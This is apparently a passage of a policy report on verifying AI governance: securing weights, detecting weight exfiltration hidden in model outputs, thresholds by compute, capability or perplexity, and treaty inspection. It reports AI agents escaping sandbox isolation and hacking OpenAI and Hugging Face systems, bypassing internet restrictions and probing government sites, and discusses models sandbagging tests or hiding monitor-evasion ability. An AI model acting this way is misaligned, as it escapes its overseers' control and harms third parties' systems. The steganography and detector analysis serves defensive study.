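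There is little public evidence of which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offered only a personal estimate because developers' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated "AI Safety Level 3" protections, but that level is on the company's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3.

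Other work suggests that the top level is still a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach it. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed set of requirements for that level, appeared only in 2026. Nevo also expects AI to help attackers with fewer resources, so defences that stop a criminal group today may not stop one in a few years.

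### How long a copy takes to leave

Developers can protect weights by storing them in fewer places and giving fewer people access. The speaker in *Security* said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers and laptops, and expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

Developers can also keep the weights encrypted while the chips are using them. This relies on trusted execution environments, which offer little assurance when a state owns the hardware.

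A limit on outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the data centre allows at most 100 gigabytes out per day, a thief needs at least 20 days to send out a complete copy. If customers' answers use 90 of those gigabytes, the thief has only 10 gigabytes a day and needs 200 days.

The delay is useful only if someone monitors the traffic. A security team that reviewed it every week would have at least two chances to notice the theft before a 20-day transfer finished, but a team that reviewed it every month might have none.

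The limit must also cover every site that holds the weights. If two data centres each had a copy and an allowance of 100 gigabytes, a thief who broke into both could take half the file from each and finish in 10 days. A limit on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive.

Companies have begun to adopt such measures. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. The framework's safeguards include encrypted weights, approval by more than one person and restrictions on outgoing data, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

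### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A provider cannot block all outgoing data, because customers need to receive the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues note that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day. An attacker who controlled the server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's answers, a technique called steganography. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect them.

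Their 2025 study proposes a check with three parts:

1. A separate server logs every request and answer, together with the random seed behind the answer.
2. An isolated verification server reruns a random sample with a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether rounding differences could explain any tokens that don't match.
3. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

The sample of messages to rerun can be small. A provider that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a 0.02% sample of all messages would include about 1,000 of those.

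#### How much an attacker could still hide

The check leaves an attacker only the choices that the verifier would accept as honest. If the verifier would accept one token at a given position, the attacker can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. For a whole answer, the limit is:

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of tokens the verifier would accept at position t, and |Aₜ| is the size of that set. This limit applies to any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, so the defender doesn't have to predict which method the attacker will use.

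Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token in doubt at about 2% of positions, or about 20 positions in a 1,000-token answer. If the verifier accepted two tokens at each of those 20 positions and one everywhere else, the answer could hide at most 20 bits. With no check and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token could carry 17 bits and the whole answer 17,000 bits.

The tests covered four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights and used 500 prompts from real conversations. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an attacker would then need more than 200 days to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model, instead of about one day.

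The same reduction would extend the 20 days in the earlier example to more than 4,000 days, or about 11 years, if all the outgoing data were answers covered by the check. By then the stolen model would probably be worthless.

The study is less clear about its false-positive rate, which it gives as below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the introduction. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would produce about five false flags at 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, only about one such answer in 20 would produce any.

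The protection also assumes that the verification server is honest, the logs are tamper-evident, and the attacker doesn't know which answers the server will check. The attacker must also have no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen backup or a signal hidden in the timing of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues stress that their method detects theft but doesn't prevent it, and that it is not enough on its own.

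#### Turning suspicious tokens into an alarm

The 2025 study left open how a security team should combine evidence from many responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classifies as dangerous. They used simulated streams of 250 responses from four models. The rule wrongly flagged at least 98% of the honest streams and missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the random seed.

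Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one token that differed from the rerun. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore keep a running score that starts at 1, rises when serious mismatches occur more often than they did in a trusted sample, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the traffic and software still resemble those in the trusted sample.

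The new detector caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could hide better. The detector caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but on a different Qwen model it missed every leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 responses.

A leak that slow is a minor threat to the weights. If each token takes up about four bytes of text, 100 gigabytes of output a day is 25 billion tokens, which could carry about 95 megabytes of stolen data. At that rate, copying the 2-terabyte model would take nearly 60 years. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses of the length in the study. Checking answers therefore protects large files much better than small secrets, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude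 that it can limit this channel but "cannot remove it".

### What an auditor can certify

A developer might claim that its safeguards are in place, or that no copy of its model exists elsewhere. An auditor can check the first claim by counting the systems that hold the weights, reviewing who has access, and sending test data to see whether the limit on outgoing data works. OpenAI's framework refers to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, according to Blockport. Independent auditors already use both information-security standards, but neither measures a company against RAND's levels.

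Nobody can prove that model weights have not been copied. An inspector can spot a stolen chip by the empty slot in the server, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Finding the model on someone else's computer would prove that a copy exists, but a failed search cannot rule one out, because the copy may be on a drive anywhere in the world.

An audit also cannot cover the period before the controls existed. If a developer installs a limit on outgoing data in January 2027, even perfect logs from that month onwards cannot show that nobody copied the model in 2026. An auditor could certify at most that no large transfer passed through the monitored routes during a given period.

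That may be good enough when the developer wants to protect its model, because the auditor wants the same thing. It is much weaker if the developer or its government wants to keep a secret copy, because the people who run the controls could have made one before the auditor arrived.

### Weights published on purpose

None of these safeguards applies to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China described the consequences in a report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation into how US companies use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation included evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

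The committees found that these models are already widespread in the US economy and that much of their use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The report compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from US networks. That equipment was easier to trace because inspectors could find it on cell towers.

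Even the companies' spending reveals little about which models they have copied. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a regulator looking for such payments would find none.

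Running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge. It doesn't reduce the risk from what the models can do. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and put its ability at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can remove the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

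The report is a political document by two Republican chairmen who want to promote American alternatives, and some of its evidence is classified. But its point about tracing doesn't depend on where a model comes from, since an American open-weight model would be just as hard to recall.

### Imitation without a copy

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models for distillation.

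Weight security does not address this problem, because the provider sells the model's answers. A daily limit of 100 gigabytes would still let out about 25 billion tokens of text. The check designed by Rinberg and colleagues would pass all of those answers, since the model produced them. Providers have to rely instead on identity checks and noticing unusual patterns of use.

The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities taken from American models. Outsiders would struggle to confirm how much, because a model's skill at a task doesn't show whether its developer copied another model's answers, used published research or found a new method.

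Stealing know-how has a similar effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal methods and design knowledge, compared with the 38 ways to steal weights in RAND's earlier work. Anyone who imitates a model or steals its methods still has to train their own, so checks on compute still apply to them, but a thief who copies the weights avoids the checks on training.

### When the model gets past the controls

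An AI model can itself be the attacker, though most security plans assume a person. In 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the episode in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and said nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

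IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that in September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the company's second such halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause ended on 1 October.

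The incidents are evidence about the barriers that keep weights from being copied, since a route that lets a model reach the internet may also let data out. Still, copying terabytes of weights to another computer is a much bigger step than reaching a chatbot. The incidents also show how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Condon reports that the AI evaluator Transluce found agents, apparently from OpenAI, that had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

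OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the connection. A typical 100-gigabit link could carry about 440 gigabytes in that time, more than a fifth of the 2-terabyte model. If outgoing data were limited to 100 gigabytes a day, spread evenly, only about 40 megabytes could leave. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system gives the order, so any delay in noticing the breach adds to that time.

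### What central hosting lets a government enforce

When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a government can stop other people from using the model by giving the developer an order. The US government did this on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic employees. The law firm called this use of export controls unprecedented.

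Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and withdrew them from all users, not only foreign ones. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government later let the company restore access for selected "trusted" US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned on 1 July.

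A single letter therefore restricted two of the world's most capable models for nearly three weeks, without new hardware or inspectors. Customers could tell that the service had stopped, but not whether Anthropic was still running the models internally or whether anyone else had a copy.

Outsiders could not check the government's reasons either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government had not published the order when Anthropic withdrew the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the order, and that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that no such review was required. When a government can switch off a model this easily, it can also do so for bad reasons.

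The order worked because Anthropic controlled the service and obeyed. If China ordered Alibaba to withdraw its Qwen models, the copies on Airbnb's servers would keep running.

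## What should a limit be counted in?

The June 2026 order named two models, but a lasting rule has to define which models it covers, and the usefulness of a check depends on the quantity it verifies. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even if the 2023 US order had stayed in force and inspectors had measured every training run perfectly, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, because they fell below the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

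A limit could instead apply to the stock of chips, to what a model can do, or to how well it predicts text. The choice matters because developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding, and the training software rewards success.

| Unit | When a verifier can know it | Does it reflect better algorithms? | Does it cover reinforcement learning? |
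|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | As an estimate before the run, as a count during it | No | Only if the rule includes it |
| Stock of chips | At any time | No | Yes, because it needs the same chips |
| Measured capability | After training | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of text | During and after pretraining | Yes, in pretraining | No |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Training the strongest models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold was close to what those models already used. The American threshold was ten times higher.

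Lawmakers can apply a FLOP threshold without first agreeing on which abilities are dangerous, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that governments might ideally approve each model based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so they instead use the size of the pretraining run, which is only sometimes a good proxy for risk.

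Compute becomes a weaker proxy for performance as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, then a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2027 will take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. By January 2031 it will take about 1.6 × 10^24, well below even the European threshold.

A fixed number can also become too strict, because developers keep training larger models. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act allows updates but has no formula for them. No single number solves both problems, because raising the threshold would spare ordinary models that have grown past 10^25 but would also exempt efficient models like those McCandlish described.

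Compute used after pretraining is another gap. A rule could count reinforcement learning towards the total, but a developer can also let a finished model work longer on each answer, which may improve it without adding any training FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expect that international rules may eventually have to cover both.

The count also has to include every site that contributed to a model, just as cloud providers would have to combine their records of a customer who uses several of them. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban would make this harder by giving a state that wanted to cheat a reason to spread training across more sites. Without a ban, developers would normally train in a few large data centres.

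### Why falling prices are a poor guide

Better algorithms also make AI cheaper to use, so a regulator might be tempted to adjust a threshold in line with prices. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, a test question that costs 30 cents to answer today will cost about 0.18 cents in two years.

These are the costs of running a model, and they can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes two. Suppose one model has 100 billion weights and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, and another has 10 billion weights and is trained on 20 trillion. Both training runs take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but if the two models perform equally well, the smaller one costs about a tenth as much to run. Cheaper chips, better software and lower profit margins also reduce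 prices.

The eight-month halving time implies that training compute falls about 2.8-fold a year, compared with 13-fold for the price. Over two years, those are factors of 8 and 169. To keep covering the same performance after two years, a regulator would lower a 10^25 threshold to 1.25 × 10^24. A regulator who used the price trend by mistake would lower it to 6 × 10^22 and have to oversee many harmless projects. The price trend is more relevant to how many people could afford to use a dangerous model once it exists.

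### The stock of chips

A cap on the number of chips limits pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of models together, so a developer gains nothing by moving work from one to another. If an agreement allowed a state 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the state could still complete a 10^26-FLOP run, but the run would take about 290 days and leave no chips for anything else.

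The cap has to be very tight to prevent such a run, and it would also restrict medical research, customer services and work on AI safety. Better algorithms would steadily increase what the permitted chips could achieve. The verifier would also have to be confident that few chips were uncounted, which is hard when a hidden site can be small.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how companies use their chips instead of how many they own. Each company would log all its work in GPU-hours, sort it by purpose, and publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the report. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit. With a limit, that research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

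Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, one with a million H100-equivalents could still misreport 60,000 of them, nearly twice the number needed for a 10^26-FLOP run in 90 days.

Someone must also decide what counts as improving capabilities, since better tools for safety research may make models more capable too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. The simplest definition that meets both conditions would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety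 and serving the public, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that scores above a set level on, for example, a test of hacking ability. This measure is closest to what most governments worry about, and it covers improvements from every source. But the verifier then has to trust the test, and a developer who wants to stay below the limit benefits from a low score.

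The verifier must first establish that the model tested is the model in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the report Scher and Thiergart wrote there mentions that a developer might submit a weaker model for the test. The proposed remedy is to run the test in a trusted execution environment and confirm that the code and weights match those used in deployment or training. Current chips may not protect that environment from a state that owns them. A match also covers only the copies the verifier knows about, and Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model.

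The verifier must also establish that the developer ran the test as stated. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking problem on each attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once. A limit of 50% would permit the model if the test allows one attempt but forbid it if the test allows ten, so the rule has to specify the test conditions. The questions should also stay secret, or the developer could prepare the model for them. Confidential computing could keep them secret, again provided that the hardware is secure.

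Even an authentic test shows only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have needed better instructions, other tools or more time. It may also have held back, because of how its developer trained it or for reasons the developer didn't intend. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems.

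MIRI says that in 2026 models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators can test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A final score also exists only after training, when someone may already have copied the weights.

### How well a model predicts text

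Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a test text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The general formula is:

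perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token at position t. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

#### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, the predictor's quality is a good guide to overall progress.

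OpenAI published figures to support the case. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The seemingly small drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

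On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal around the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

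Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP here. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with half the compute, the FLOP count halves, but a limit on loss would still apply. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained informative while models outgrew many benchmarks. Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

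#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit on loss would not be enough to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

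His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal capability index and the losses from OpenAI's data, as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

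A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, he argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

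#### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, separating the effect of lower perplexity from that of later release. At equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

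If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly if the cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods. Kaplan expects them to do that, which would make the slowdown smaller.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that he had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies and is far removed from practical tests of danger. Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.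 Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be worthwhile, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

### Could an outsider check the figures?

Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, say who would check compliance or set a penalty for violations, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Compliance would be difficult to check with the figures OpenAI has published. Cotra and Denain report that these figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. An outsider would need both that code and the models as they were before reinforcement learning.

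The companies' numbers aren't comparable either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that even on the same text, different ways of dividing it into tokens give different scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. If a rule prohibited losses per token below 0.80, the second model would break it and the first would not.

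This part of the problem looks solvable. Ivanov adjusted for the difference in tokens and tested each model on text that appeared after its training data ended. The results were similar for web pages, code and a mixture of other material. A verifier could also use a common unit and new text.

An artificially high reported loss would be much harder to rule out than an artificially low one. A low loss on fresh, secret text is strong evidence that a model predicts well, because it has to predict the words, but a high loss is weak evidence that it predicts poorly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter. Developers under a cap would want to report a high loss, so they would have a reason to distort the measure in the direction where it is least reliable.

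The verifier would also have to confirm that the model tested was the one the developer went on to train and release. Capability tests have the same problem, and the same doubts about secure hardware apply.

Kaplan's additional measures would make a limit harder to evade, but they are no easier for outsiders to check. The scores he cites come from an internal Anthropic index. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires access to a company's staff and records. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is especially hard to trust, because a model with that ability might also hide it during the test.

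To make their proposed GPU-hour reports more reliable, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include the numbers in financial disclosures or another document where false statements carry legal liability. Executives would then have a strong reason to check the figures before signing them. The same approach could apply to loss and capability figures. Legal liability would do little, however, to deter a government that wanted its companies to report false numbers.

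## How would each point behave under an international treaty?

When a government is under suspicion, a check at any enforcement point works only if that government agrees to it or cannot prevent it. A power meter outside a data centre gives good evidence, for example, but inspectors can't install one in a country that refuses to let them in.

Ansari compared the 20 hardware-level mechanisms with the kinds of agreement they might serve and found that domestic regulators can largely manage with billing records, identity checks and other tools that exist or nearly exist. A treaty among many states would rely heavily on mechanisms that are among the least mature: meters in the chips, proof of how developers trained their models, FlexHEG reports and off-switches. Ansari puts these at least six to eight years away. Physical inspection is the main exception, because a treaty needs it and inspectors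 could begin now.

### What developers and governments have asked for

The most prominent call for such tools came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom had signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by late July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, who later disagreed about limits on perplexity. The total had passed 1,200 by 29 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

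The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option of slowing down, but they don't propose a limit or a place to enforce one.

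Governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements of the dialogue, including the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two are nearly identical, and neither mentions verification.

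US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials days earlier. Those talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

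In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. The agreement would also be unusually hard to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

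Chinese and Western researchers have gone further than their governments on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each can check. They treat oversight, technical proof and verification infrastructure as complementary, but caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need testing with public authorities and industry.

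China would also need an institution to negotiate the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It forecasts that at least a year or two of work will produce a layered arrangement of technical and political channels rather than a single arms-control treaty.

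### One state polices its exports

The United States already controls chip exports without China's consent. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield, who describes these controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for advanced AI chips. The controls lack inspections that would let the United States check what happens to the chips after a sale.

Chips provide limited evidence. If a registered chip stops responding to location checks, the regulator learns that it may be missing, but not where it went. An owner who has smuggled it has no reason to connect it, and the rival state has no duty to admit inspectors to look for it.

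If a chip needed a regularly renewed licence, the exporter would be able to disable it after the sale by refusing renewal, even without evidence of how the owner was using it. Ansari therefore considers remote disablement a strong technical fit for a treaty between rivals. However, the political objection to a foreign off-switch is equally strong.

Power meters, network recorders and other outside sensors need access to the building. Without that access, the exporting state would have to rely on satellites and intelligence. Harack and colleagues think these can broadly reveal what another state is doing, such as investing in chips and power plants, but do not expect them to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

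Know-your-customer rules reach further, but only through companies that obey the exporter's laws or need its chips. For example, they may identify a Chinese customer of a Malaysian data centre, but not a customer of a Chinese provider that uses Chinese chips. Watermarks don't help here because they give no evidence about chips or training.

Securing model weights depends least on foreign consent, because the exporting state can protect its developers' models at home. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong chip controls and very strong cybersecurity might make an international agreement unnecessary for a time. If these measures preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic rules.

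That argument fails if the rival has enough computing power of its own. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and Huawei's production in 2026 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. US export rules give Washington no right to inspect any of these chips.

In this scenario the exporting state has to trust resellers, cloud companies and the governments of countries in between. The rival has no agreement to withdraw from, but it can replace imported chips with its own. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up the growth of the rival's chip industry, while lenient ones allow evasion to continue. If the countries in between stopped cooperating, the exporter would keep its satellites and its protected models but lose much of its evidence about the chips it had sold.

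### The United States and China admit inspectors

A bilateral agreement would let each state check the other's declarations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a version in which both states must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. Developers, cloud providers and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access when it found a discrepancy. The two states would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond.

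Daley's agreement would provide warning but would not limit anyone's progress. It depends on neither state expecting a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival and even less to accept a cap on training, and verification can't create a shared interest in doing either.

#### What inspectors can do now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not yet mature. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, examine them for tampering, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips between visits. MIRI thinks this could start almost immediately.

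MIRI suggests an arrangement like START, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, under which American and Russian inspectors visited bases in each other's countries to count weapons. Counting is more informative for missiles than for chips, because START limited the number of missiles deployed. Inspectors who find the declared 100,000 chips in a data centre still don't know whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

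A treaty could narrow what chips can be used for by limiting the connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. The slow links could carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips normally need to exchange during training. Inspectors could check and monitor the connections without seeing any code.

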